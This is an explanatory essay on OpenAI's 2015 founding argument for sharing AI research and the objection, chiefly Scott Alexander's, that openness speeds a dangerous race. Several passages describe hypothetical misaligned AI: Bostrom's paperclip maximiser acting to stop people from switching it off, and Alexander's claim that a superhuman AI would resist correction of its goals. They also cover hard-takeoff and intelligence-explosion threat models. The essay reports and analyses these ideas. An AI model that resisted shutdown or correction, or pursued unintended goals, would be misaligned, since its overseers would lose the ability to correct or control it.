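# OpenAI's 2015 case for openly shared AI and the objection that sharing speeds a dangerous race

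## Openness, misalignment and concentrated power as they stood in 2015

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, promised to share its work with everyone. They argued that if many people had advanced artificial intelligence, no one company could use it to dominate the rest. They were mainly concerned about Google. Critics soon answered that sharing would make matters worse, because careless developers would get the technology along with careful ones, and competition among many close rivals would leave nobody time to make it safe. OpenAI began to retreat from openness within a few years, and its founding promises were the subject of a trial in 2026.

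Both sides assumed that AI might someday outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, a level of ability called superintelligence. Their arguments also relied on terms and recent events that a newcomer will not know.

### What developers can share

Openness in AI can mean several things. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper on the dispute by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in its final form in 2017, lists source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals as things a developer may share or hold back. The list should also include trained weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a neural network learns from its data. A paper explains how a method works, and source code saves outsiders from having to rebuild it. Releasing the weights, usually called "open weights", goes further because anyone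 who has them can run the finished system without paying to train it.

A laboratory can combine different kinds of openness. It might publish its papers but keep its code private, or release a model's weights without describing the training data. Each kind also comes in degrees. In April 2015 Microsoft released its deep learning toolkit, CNTK, to academic researchers under a restricted licence, and in January 2016 it released the toolkit to everyone. Bostrom describes an extreme case, which no large developer has tried, in which a laboratory keeps webcams and microphones on at all times so that outsiders can listen to research conversations and management meetings.

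The risk of sharing depends on what is shared. A laboratory that publishes the code of a nearly finished superintelligence gives a reckless rival almost everything it needs to build one, while publishing safety methods or plans gives that rival little help in building anything.

### How open the companies were

AI research in 2015 was unusually open for a commercial field. Bostrom notes that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese search company, regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. In December 2014, *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) set out the design of Baidu's new speech recogniser, so competitors could read how it worked. The system learned from examples to cope with background noise and differences between speakers, whereas older systems needed components that engineers had designed by hand.

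Apple was the exception that people in the field talked about. In October 2015 MacDailyNews (2015) reprinted a Bloomberg Businessweek report that Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu were all due to present papers at that year's Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the field's main gatherings, but Apple was not. Until December 2016, Apple did not allow its AI researchers to publish. According to Fortune (2016), the ban made it harder for the company to hire good people and led some to wonder whether Apple was at the cutting edge.

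Companies were slower to release code. In January 2015, Facebook published some of its software for deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, the method behind most of the decade's progress). VentureBeat called the release notable because open-source contributions in the area had been uncommon. Facebook AI Research had written the software for Torch, a programming environment that Google, DeepMind and Twitter also used. The lab reported that its code ran one basic operation up to 23.5 times as fast as the best public alternative, but at most 1.84 times as fast for the smallest filters.

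Google followed on 9 November with TensorFlow, the system its own researchers used to run their experiments. Dean and Monga (2015) explained in *TensorFlow* that Google's earlier system, DistBelief, was so closely tied to the company's internal systems that sharing research code outside was nearly impossible. Thomas reported in *Microsoft open sources Distributed Machine Learning Toolkit* that Microsoft's laboratory in Asia released a toolkit for training across many computers in the same week. Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, which built Deep Speech, released a program for training speech systems later, on 14 January 2016, according to Baidu Research. RE-WORK, a conference organiser, described this as the first code the laboratory had offered to outsiders.

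Facebook's laboratory said it shared its tools because science moves faster when researchers do so. Companies also had a more self-interested reason to share, because the best young researchers wanted to make a name for themselves and preferred employers who let them publish. A company competing for them therefore had reason to be open even if it didn't care about the public good. Apple's trouble with hiring supports this explanation. But a company that shares in order to recruit may stop once a discovery is worth more to it than the recruits.

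The releases also did not put outsiders on a level with Google. DistBelief had spread training over thousands of processor cores in Google's data centres, and a free copy of TensorFlow included neither the data centres nor the data. At launch, Google released the tools but not its best image-recognition model, which it promised to release "soon". Outsiders might not even be able to repeat published work from the paper alone. Gundersen, in an essay for the OECD, cites a 2022 suggestion that 70 percent of AI research was irreproducible. The figure is rough and comes from later, but nothing indicates that the field was more careful in 2015.

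AI research was already fairly open in 2015, and OpenAI's founders worried about what would happen to it when the stakes rose.

### An AI out of control, and an AI under one company's control

Bostrom divides the long-term difficulties of advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions that such AI empowers use it for the common good.

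His best-known illustration of the control problem is a paperclip factory whose owners put a very capable AI in charge and give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A weak system would run the machines well. A superintelligent one would see the factory, the city around it and eventually the planet as material for paperclips. It would also act to prevent people from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips. This would happen without malice, because the designers wrote down a goal that left out nearly everything they cared about and the machine pursued it. Misalignment is the general term for an AI's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend.

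In 2015 many AI researchers thought the scenario far-fetched, and some had said so for years. The Singularity Institute, a small American charity, had long warned that building an AI without proof that it would behave well would probably end in disaster. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel summarised the argument that such an AI would probably improve very suddenly into a superhuman mind, and that most possible minds do not share humans' complicated and fragile values. Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises. In a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who would later work at OpenAI and then lead its rival Anthropic, wondered whether that whole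 way of looking at the matter was "completely off".

AI could concentrate political power even if it worked as intended. Two months before OpenAI's launch, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard pointed out in *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015) that Google had data on the interests of hundreds of millions of people, Facebook on their friendships and Amazon on their purchases, while phone companies could track the movements of much of the world's population. If one of those companies had an AI that worked perfectly and was better than any human at persuading, investing and inventing, it could keep the AI for itself and use it to outbid every competitor, steer what voters read and design products nobody else could match. Governments would then have to bargain with the company. Altman had something like this in mind when he told a journalist, in an interview that appears in Slate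 Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that OpenAI's technology would be usable by everyone "instead of useable by, say, just Google".

A remedy for either misalignment or concentrated power can worsen the other. An AI that obeys its owner in everything would concentrate power in that owner's hands. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI obey, giving it to everyone increases the number of people who can cause an accident. Much of the dispute over OpenAI is about which danger is more likely.

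### Takeoff and racing

It also depends on how fast AI improves. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from weak to superhuman so fast, perhaps in days or hours, that society has no time to respond. People who expect one usually argue that an AI good at AI research could improve itself, and that the improved version could do so again, faster. In a slow takeoff, the same change takes years or decades.

If AI improves slowly, people can learn from mistakes in alignment. Faults show up in systems too weak to do lasting harm, engineers repair them, and legislators have time to act. After a hard takeoff, engineers may get only one chance to test a control method on a superhuman system.

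A lead in AI is more likely to concentrate power if takeoff is fast. If the climb to superintelligence takes ten years, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival will stay roughly matched with it. If the climb takes a weekend, the company will have a superintelligence while the rival still has an ordinary program, and six months is more than enough time to make sure the rival never catches up. People who expect a hard takeoff therefore have more reason to fear both misalignment and concentrated power than people who expect a slow one. They also have reason to care a great deal about who reaches superintelligence first and how careful they are.

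The last term is the racing dynamic, in which developers accept more risk in order to finish before their rivals. Suppose two laboratories would each like to test their systems for three months before switching them on. If each expects the other to skip the tests, each has a reason to skip them too, even though both would be safer if both waited. Testing for three months could lose a laboratory its lead if it were only a week ahead, but not if it were a year ahead. Anything that narrows the gap between developers, including sharing, may therefore affect how carefully they work.

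### The year before OpenAI

These ideas had circulated for years among a small number of people before reaching a large public in 2014. That January, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders, including Demis Hassabis, openly aimed to build general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn any task a person can. Tallinn had told GiveWell in 2011 that Google was the only big company really working on this, and now it also owned the most ambitious laboratory in the field. In the summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the control problem that became a bestseller. Musk recommended it to his followers in August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon. By the end of 2014, a newspaper reader could have encountered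 both the fear of misaligned AI and the fear of concentrated power, with Google as the obvious candidate to hold that power.

### Earlier arguments about secrecy

The question of whether to share a dangerous technology is much older. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) addressed it in his essay "The Weapon of Openness". The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness should be that of a democracy. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He conceded that openness also strengthens adversaries, but claimed that in a long peacetime rivalry an open society gains more than it gives away.

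Kantrowitz gave two reasons for favoring openness over secrecy. The first was that technology advances through trial and the elimination of error, and secrecy hampers both. Outsiders cannot offer new ideas to a project they don't know about, and powerful people can protect errors that their money or reputation depends on when no independent critic can challenge them. The second was that secrecy corrupts officials, who learn to use classification to hide failure and win quarrels with other agencies. This habit spreads slowly, so he accepted that secrecy can work for a short time in an emergency, as it did in the Second World War. He would also have kept some things secret indefinitely, such as the positions of submarines. He named artificial intelligence, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, among the coming technologies with military uses comparable to nuclear weapons, and thought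 the world would need much more openness to live with them.

The essay offers little evidence beyond a broad correlation between open societies and industrial progress, and a few American cases. Its argument also fits poorly with the many private firms that develop products in secret and do very well. More important here, Kantrowitz was thinking about enemies and did not consider a technology that might escape the control of its own well-meaning inventor.

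In late 2010 and in 2011, commenters on LessWrong, an internet forum where many of the early writers on AI risk met, debated whether well-meaning developers should publish their code. One opponent of sharing argued that releasing a nearly finished general AI would replace one decision about whether it is safe to launch with many separate decisions, and that the hastiest group would win. A defender replied that there would be a race whether or not anyone shared, and that shared code would at least stop a disreputable organisation from pulling far ahead. The defender added that if the people in charge of an open project misbehaved, others could copy the code and run a better version. The opponent objected that having a good AI does not stop somebody else from running a bad one. The defender thought a good AI was some defence, and certainly better than none.

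The opponent then listed four conditions that would have to hold for sharing to protect anyone, and gave each a probability. There must be no sudden leap in capability (40 percent). Sharing must be enforced well enough that no bad organisation can add secret improvements to the public code (20 percent). Competing AIs must balance one another at every stage of development (5 percent), and nobody must be able to gain power by settling for a machine with less stable goals (50 percent). If the conditions are treated as independent, the chance that all four hold is 1 in 500. The numbers were guesses, and the defender rejected most of the analysis. He fully expected some organisations to keep secrets, but still thought open code would spread power more evenly than closed code.

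A second exchange, in the comments on *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a post about the Singularity Institute's finances, was about who benefits from sharing. The critic said that if well-meaning groups share their work and unscrupulous ones do not, the unscrupulous have the shared work plus their own. The defender answered that sharing requires a sacrifice and is therefore a credible sign of good intentions, which well-meaning groups could use to find one another and form a network larger than any secretive rival. The defender added that much of the technology would end up in every phone anyway, where nobody could hide it.

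Another participant was less afraid of villains, who want to rule the Earth for a while, than of well-meaning people who make mistakes when setting the goals of a machine that will shape everything afterwards. The defender disagreed and thought a person has more to fear from a machine that works properly for someone else than from an accident.

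## OpenAI's founding argument for sharing AI, 2015

In early 2015, before he proposed giving advanced AI away, Sam Altman wanted governments to regulate it. He was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Californian firm that funds and advises start-ups. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he argued that good rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which mattered because so much would depend on the first superhuman system. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their AI could do, without having to disclose how it worked. Past a certain point, they might have to develop it only on computers not connected to any network. As a precedent for secrecy, he mentioned SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium that the American government had classified.

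By December 2015, Sam Altman was promising that anything OpenAI made would be available to everyone. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* covers much of what happened in the months before. It compiles messages that were released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman or published by OpenAI in 2024. They are only a selection, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, so they weren't writing to win it.

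### From a "Manhattan Project" to a foundation

On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good to him for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and thought he could get many of the top 50 or so researchers to join. He proposed that a non-profit hold the technology so that it belonged to the world, and that the researchers could earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

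So far, this reasoning supports a second strong laboratory but not openness, and the wartime project Altman named was extremely secretive. Altman also did not explain what was wrong with Google. Musk gave his own reasons years later, as Fortune (2023) reported. He said that after buying DeepMind, Google had "probably two-thirds" of the world's AI researchers and practically infinite money and computing power, and that its co-founder Larry Page "did not care about safety". The two-thirds figure is Musk's impression, and he had fallen out with Page, who had been his friend.

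Altman first proposed spreading AI widely on 24 June, when he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. He proposed starting with a team of seven to ten people in a spare YC building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in YC's start-ups, so that their financial gains wouldn't depend on what they built. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

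The plan fitted poorly with its aim of using AI to empower individuals, because five wealthy men would govern the foundation that owned the first general AI and would settle the hard questions about its use. Altman also left open how much of its work the laboratory would share, expecting an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't".

On 20 November 2015, Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The board would begin with Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who was to direct the research, and would later elect two outsiders. Musk replied without addressing the rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, and he thought that YC shares on top of a non-profit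 salary would muddle people's incentives.

Altman's proposed rule, that a dangerous technology stay inside the laboratory until the board agreed to release it, was not in the bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016. Those bylaws, which OpenAI later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the State of California, give the board all the powers of the corporation, so the directors could still have forbidden a release. But under the bylaws alone, a researcher could publish unless somebody intervened.

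### What OpenAI announced

On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening. In this draft, OpenAI's philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" so that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". Altman's revision kept both the promise to disseminate the technology and the warning about concentration. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware the same day, was more cautious. It committed the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but did not define "applicable".

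The text that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December was weaker than either draft. It replaced the promise to disseminate technology with a belief that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not require researchers to publish, and it did not mention releasing data or trained weights.

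In the announcement, the founders put more weight on what kind of organization OpenAI was than on what it would release. They wrote that AI had surprised people so often that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. When it did, they argued, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. A non-profit could do so because it did not have to earn a return for shareholders. This is a reason to trust OpenAI with advanced AI, but it doesn't imply that OpenAI should share anything.

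The sentence about distribution exists in two versions. OpenAI's own page has "as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reproduced the announcement on launch day, 11 December, for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, has "as is possible safely". The passage from OpenAI's website in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* also has "safely". The word is missing from Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), also dated 11 December, and from the passage that Slate Star Codex quoted six days later. Both wordings were therefore circulating on the first day, and the surviving copies do not show which came first or why there are two.

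The word "safely" means OpenAI would spread AI only until doing so became dangerous, and could hold something back without breaking its promise. If the word is left out, the only stated limit is what is possible. A generous reader might take "possible" to include "possible without disaster", but the literal wording would support someone who wanted to hold OpenAI to full release.

OpenAI's early filings did not settle how much it had to share. In 2016 it told the American tax authority that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release software under open-source licences. According to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it also told the authority that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. The two statements are compatible, since the owner of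 a program can license it to everyone, but an owner can also choose not to license later programs.

On launch day, Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, welcomed OpenAI because commercial interests guided most AI research, even when companies published it. But she questioned why everyone involved came from the technology industry, and would have liked to see people from Washington, or activists who believed that algorithms had already treated their communities unfairly. She worried that programmers build their own view of the world into their systems. Sharing those systems does not give the public a say in how they work.

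### Altman's answer about Dr. Evil

Musk and Altman promised more in a launch-day interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex quoted at length. Musk said that some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, as opposed to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether OpenAI's own work might surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected it would, but that it would be open source and anything the group developed would be available to everyone. People who adapted it would not have to share their versions. His answer made no exception for dangerous technology, although three weeks earlier he had wanted the board to approve the release of such technology.

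Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, the villain who tries to take over the world in the Austin Powers films. Musk called it an excellent question and said that they had debated it quite a bit. Altman did not deny that Dr. Evil would get the technology too. He argued that most people are good, so "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements", and he expected "many, many AIs" to work to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought this far more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If such an AI went "off the rails" or Dr. Evil got hold of it, he said, nothing could counteract it, and "then we're really in a bad place".

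Altman's comparison is loosely worded. He may have meant that a future with many AIs is more likely, or that many AIs are more likely than one to keep villains in check. Only the second reading answers Levy, and Altman supported it only with the analogy to human society. The last part of his answer is more careful than critics sometimes allow, because it covers misalignment (the AI that goes off the rails) as well as misuse. His remedy for both was other AIs strong enough to fight back. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied that anyone who could control the first superintelligence, even Dr. Evil, would be doing better than people could reasonably expect.

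In a passage from the interview that Elektor Magazine quoted, Musk explained why he thought most AIs would be on the right side. He hoped that each person would be "essentially symbiotic with AI", instead of facing a large central intelligence that was "kind of an other". He said that email, social media and phone apps already make people superhuman in effect, and that people think of them as extensions of themselves. Elektor Magazine concluded that AI of this kind would be as good and as bad for humanity as people now are for each other.

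That is reassuring if most people are decent and the AI does what they want. An email program doesn't pursue goals of its own, but people in 2015 worried about AI that might. Musk said only that OpenAI would try to guide AI towards being an extension of its users "to the degree that we can". His picture of the future assumes that somebody has worked out how to keep a superhuman system an extension of its user's will, which is close to what Bostrom calls the control problem.

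### The argument in four premises

The founders never set out their reasoning in one place. Put together from the emails, the announcement and the interview, it comes to four premises:

1. Advanced AI is coming whether or not OpenAI builds it.
2. It would be dangerous for a single company or person to hold it alone.
3. Many AIs of similar strength would restrain a bad one.
4. Free release produces many AIs of similar strength.

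If all of these are true, people who want AI to go well should build it and give it away.

Altman thought AI was coming anyway because humanity could not be persuaded or forced to stop. He may have been right, but a new laboratory could still change when AI arrives. Suppose Google alone would have built superhuman AI in 2045, and a rival that publishes everything helps the whole field get there in 2035. The people working on how to control it have then lost ten years. So the claim that AI was coming anyway supports founding OpenAI only if its work would not bring AI forward by much, or if the extra time would have been of little use. Altman had reason to care about that time, because in *Machine intelligence, part 2* he had guessed that superhuman AI was probably decades away and had called for intensive safety research to start at once.

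The danger of one party holding advanced AI alone depends on how large an advantage it gives its first owner. If competitors can catch up within a year or two, or a government can step in, one company's lead is an ordinary business problem. If it is dangerous for anyone to hold advanced AI alone, that includes OpenAI. In May Altman had proposed only that someone other than Google develop it first, which would have changed who posed the danger without removing it. OpenAI answered in its announcement that it had no shareholders. Non-profit status removes one motive for abusing power, but it doesn't prevent ambition or honest mistakes. The founders' objection would therefore apply to their own laboratory unless they gave the technology away or at least shared control of it.

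Mutual restraint among AIs depends on the most conditions. Human society can contain its villains partly because no person is much stronger than a few others together, and because police and courts exist. For AIs to do the same, they must be similarly strong when trouble occurs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, stated this condition in March 2016, when he wrote of "many agents with about the same capabilities" and added that he would not claim to have all the answers. The AIs' owners must also be able to control them, since a thousand misaligned AIs do not protect anyone from another. Finally, defence must be about as easy as attack. If Dr. Evil's AI designs a contagious disease, a million well-behaved AIs may identify it quickly but be unable to make and deliver a vaccine before it spreads. Bostrom later examined whether a world of many AIs would be stable in this way.

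Altman himself had given a reason to doubt that AIs would be of similar strength. In an earlier blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he warned that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", though he said it might also be more gradual. If progress did go vertical, the first AI to take off would have no equals when it mattered. This is a problem for the founders' argument because one company's lead is most frightening in such a hard takeoff, while AIs are most likely to keep one another in check in a slow one. The argument is strongest between these extremes, where a lead is large enough to be dangerous but other developers still have time to catch up once someone gives them the technology.

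Free release puts people on an equal footing only if OpenAI releases what they lack. In February 2016, Sutskever thought the field could not yet build AI because it lacked key ideas. He wrote to Musk that top people produced the ideas, and that massive clusters of computers were very worth having but less important. If he was right, a good paper gives its readers most of what they need. But the same paper is most useful to the companies with the largest data centres, including Google, if computing power matters more. Sutskever was not certain, since he conceded that computers might also be too slow.

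Altman's terms made the problem worse because those who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Google could have taken everything OpenAI published, added its own unpublished improvements and stayed ahead of everyone. Some open-source licences require people who distribute a modified program to release their changes. Such a licence would have helped a little, but not against a company that kept its version for internal use.

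OpenAI also had to be near the front of the field, because sharing research that was years behind Google's would not let others match Google. Its plan to distribute AI therefore relied on hiring some of the best researchers in the world, most of whom already had good jobs.

### Sharing as a way to hire

On 22 November 2015, Brockman told Musk that the announcement should above all appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely and talked about humanity winning rather than any particular company. He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk also wanted to win over the general public. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to Fortune (2024), but Musk wanted a larger figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared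 with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments. It later said that, as a non-profit, it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

When Musk sent his draft opening for the press release on 8 December, he told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The best-known statement of OpenAI's ideals was therefore also meant to recruit people.

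On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day and that its people were already cornering his recruits at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour before the announcement, he reported that everyone felt great and was saying that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" and that recruitment was their top priority.

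Brockman's figures from February 2016 give a rough idea of the pay gap between OpenAI and its rivals. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year and added $100,000 the day after the launch. According to Brockman, Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire from Google, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI also offered stakes in YC's start-ups, which narrowed the gap, but some people still took a large pay cut to join. Apple, which did not let its researchers publish, was offering $550,000 in cash, and Brockman did not think that anyone good was accepting. He was a competitor repeating what he had heard, but his account of Apple is consistent with the idea that researchers will give up a good deal of money to work openly on something they believe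 in.

The recruiting case for openness does not depend on any of the four premises. Letting researchers publish would help a laboratory hire even if a world of many AIs turned out to be a terrible idea. But the recruiting case justifies much less than Altman promised Levy. Papers and some code are enough to build a researcher's reputation, and few people would turn down a job because the employer would not release a superhuman AI to the public. The case also applies only while publishing helps with hiring. Three weeks after the launch, Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and gave recruitment as the reason to share everything until then.

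The public-interest case seems to have been more than advertising. Altman wrote to Musk about a distributed future in a private email in June, months before there was an announcement to draft. That email was partly a pitch, since he thought Musk's support would help with recruiting. But the worry about one company controlling AI continued after the hiring campaign had succeeded, and Musk, at least, seems to have felt it strongly.

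On 19 February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Three days later he answered Brockman's questions about pay by telling him to go higher. Either OpenAI got the best people in the world, he wrote, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He cited nothing DeepMind had said or written to support that description.

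In this email, Musk mixes the two cases. He wanted researchers so that OpenAI could beat DeepMind, because he was afraid of a single AI in charge of everything. But beating DeepMind could conflict with giving AI to everyone, since DeepMind could read whatever OpenAI published. The more Musk feared that DeepMind would win, the more reason he had to keep OpenAI's best ideas from it.

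## Scott Alexander's objection and the first public replies, 2015–2016

On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He thought the founders were worrying about who would own a superhuman AI when nobody yet knew how to control one. He argued that publishing the research would use up the time people needed to learn how. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent the essay to Musk, and others answered it in public.

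### A bomb that anyone could build

Alexander begins with an alternative history. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and Alexander imagines that the elites of the next decade took the idea seriously. They fear that the first nation to have the bomb, say America, will rule the world. They become more frightened when their physicists find that the bomb needs uranium, which is rare enough for one country to control the supply. So they design a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from Model T engine parts, although a slight mistake in building it would blow up the hemisphere. Satisfied that nobody can now monopolise atomic weapons, they send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

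The elites in Alexander's story are right that a monopoly would be dangerous, and their remedy does prevent one. But it fails because one clumsy builder among millions is enough to kill everyone. The story depends on mistakes being easy to make and fatal to bystanders, so Alexander had to argue in the rest of the essay that this is true of AI.

### The careful developer and the careless one

Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two researchers in a race. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Testing might take years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair in Dr. Good's favor.

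Alexander argued that publication removes the advantage a talented, careful team would have over a careless rival. In his example, Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and puts them online, but holds off building a superintelligence until it has finished testing. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them on his supercomputer without doing the tests. Alexander concluded that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the speed of AI research, since everyone can run the existing designs at full power and the least careful person will do so first.

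This risk grows quickly with the number of developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer able to run a dangerous system has a 1 percent chance of launching it untested, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 percent with one developer, almost 10 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. An untested launch can therefore be likely even when almost all developers are careful, which counts against Altman's argument to Levy that AI in many hands would be safe because most people are good.

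### Why a mistake might be final

Alexander thought a careless launch could be worse than an ordinary accident because people might not be able to switch the system off and try again. He thought AI could become superhuman too fast for anyone to step in, and that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would resist correction.

Alexander's case for a hard takeoff starts from evolution. By his count, it took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suggested scoring animals by the evolutionary work that went into their minds. A nematode worm might get 1, a cow 90, a chimpanzee 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100. Lions often ate *Homo erectus*, while modern humans have to pass laws to protect lions, though only a tenth of a point separates the two species. He also thought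 that human intelligence was limited mostly by physical constraints that computers don't have, such as the width of the birth canal. Once researchers can build something as clever as a cow, they might reach the human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many again.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores are made up and people who made spears tens of thousands of years ago had much the same brains as people who made nuclear weapons. The fast part of Alexander's timeline therefore mostly reflects accumulated knowledge. It shows that a species can become powerful very quickly, but not that it does so by adding neurons.

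Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), put the question more exactly in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, which MIRI's *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016) announced on 2 March. In the interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that everything depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose an AI improves itself by one unit, the improved version then finds a further gain of *k* units, the next version *k*² units, and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the gains shrink and their total never passes 2. If *k* is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and the total is over 1,100 after 50 rounds. The process becomes an intelligence explosion if *k* stays above 1 for long enough, and fizzles if *k*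 is below 1.

Yudkowsky thought the explosion was more plausible. He said that chess programs did not run into diminishing returns when they passed the human level, and that hominids did not need vastly larger brains than chimpanzees to become much more capable. The chess example is good evidence that human ability is not a ceiling, but weaker evidence about the speed of an explosion, because people, not the programs themselves, made the improvements over decades.

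Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander directly on 16 March in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a fast takeoff unlikely because he expected the first human-level AI to need computers that only a few institutions could afford, and the winner of the race to be using them fairly efficiently. The AI would then have little spare hardware to take over and few easy efficiency gains to find. It would also need time to gain knowledge, which it could get only by interacting with the world.

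Hibbard also doubted that one could simply multiply the number of neurons by ten. Mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of ten thousand, but their network diameter (roughly, the number of connections a signal must cross to get from one part to another) stays at about 2.6. Larger brains have more connections per neuron. If AI resembles a mammal's brain, the number of connections will have to grow faster than the number of neurons.

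These are reasons to expect a slower climb, but it could still take only months. The claim about efficiency is the most doubtful, since the first working version of a program usually leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Alexander begins his argument about control with Google Maps, which occasionally told people to drive off a cliff despite having a simple task, excellent engineers and tens of millions of users. Google could quietly patch the program. But an AI more powerful than its makers might understand that they had given it a goal by mistake and still have no reason to give that goal up. Similarly, Alexander argued, we would fight aliens who announced that they had created us and had meant us to eat our children, then asked us to line up for the corrected gene.

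Developers would therefore have to get an AI's goals right while it was still weak. This is difficult because a superhuman AI can cause trouble in many ways that an AI as clever as a cow cannot, so good behaviour in the weaker AI is poor evidence of how the stronger one will behave. Alexander believed it might be possible with a great deal of thought and testing. Publication would take away the time for that work, because Dr. Amoral could launch the cow-level AI while Dr. Good was still studying it.

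### What the founders were afraid of

Alexander couldn't tell what kind of monopoly OpenAI wanted to prevent, so he considered the possibilities. One was that a single company would own software everybody needed. Microsoft had been in that position with Windows, and people expected it to take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it. Another was that AI would make the rich richer, which he found an odd thing to fear from a product that costs almost nothing to copy. Rich people might get better versions, but he didn't think that was comparable to "human race likely destroyed".

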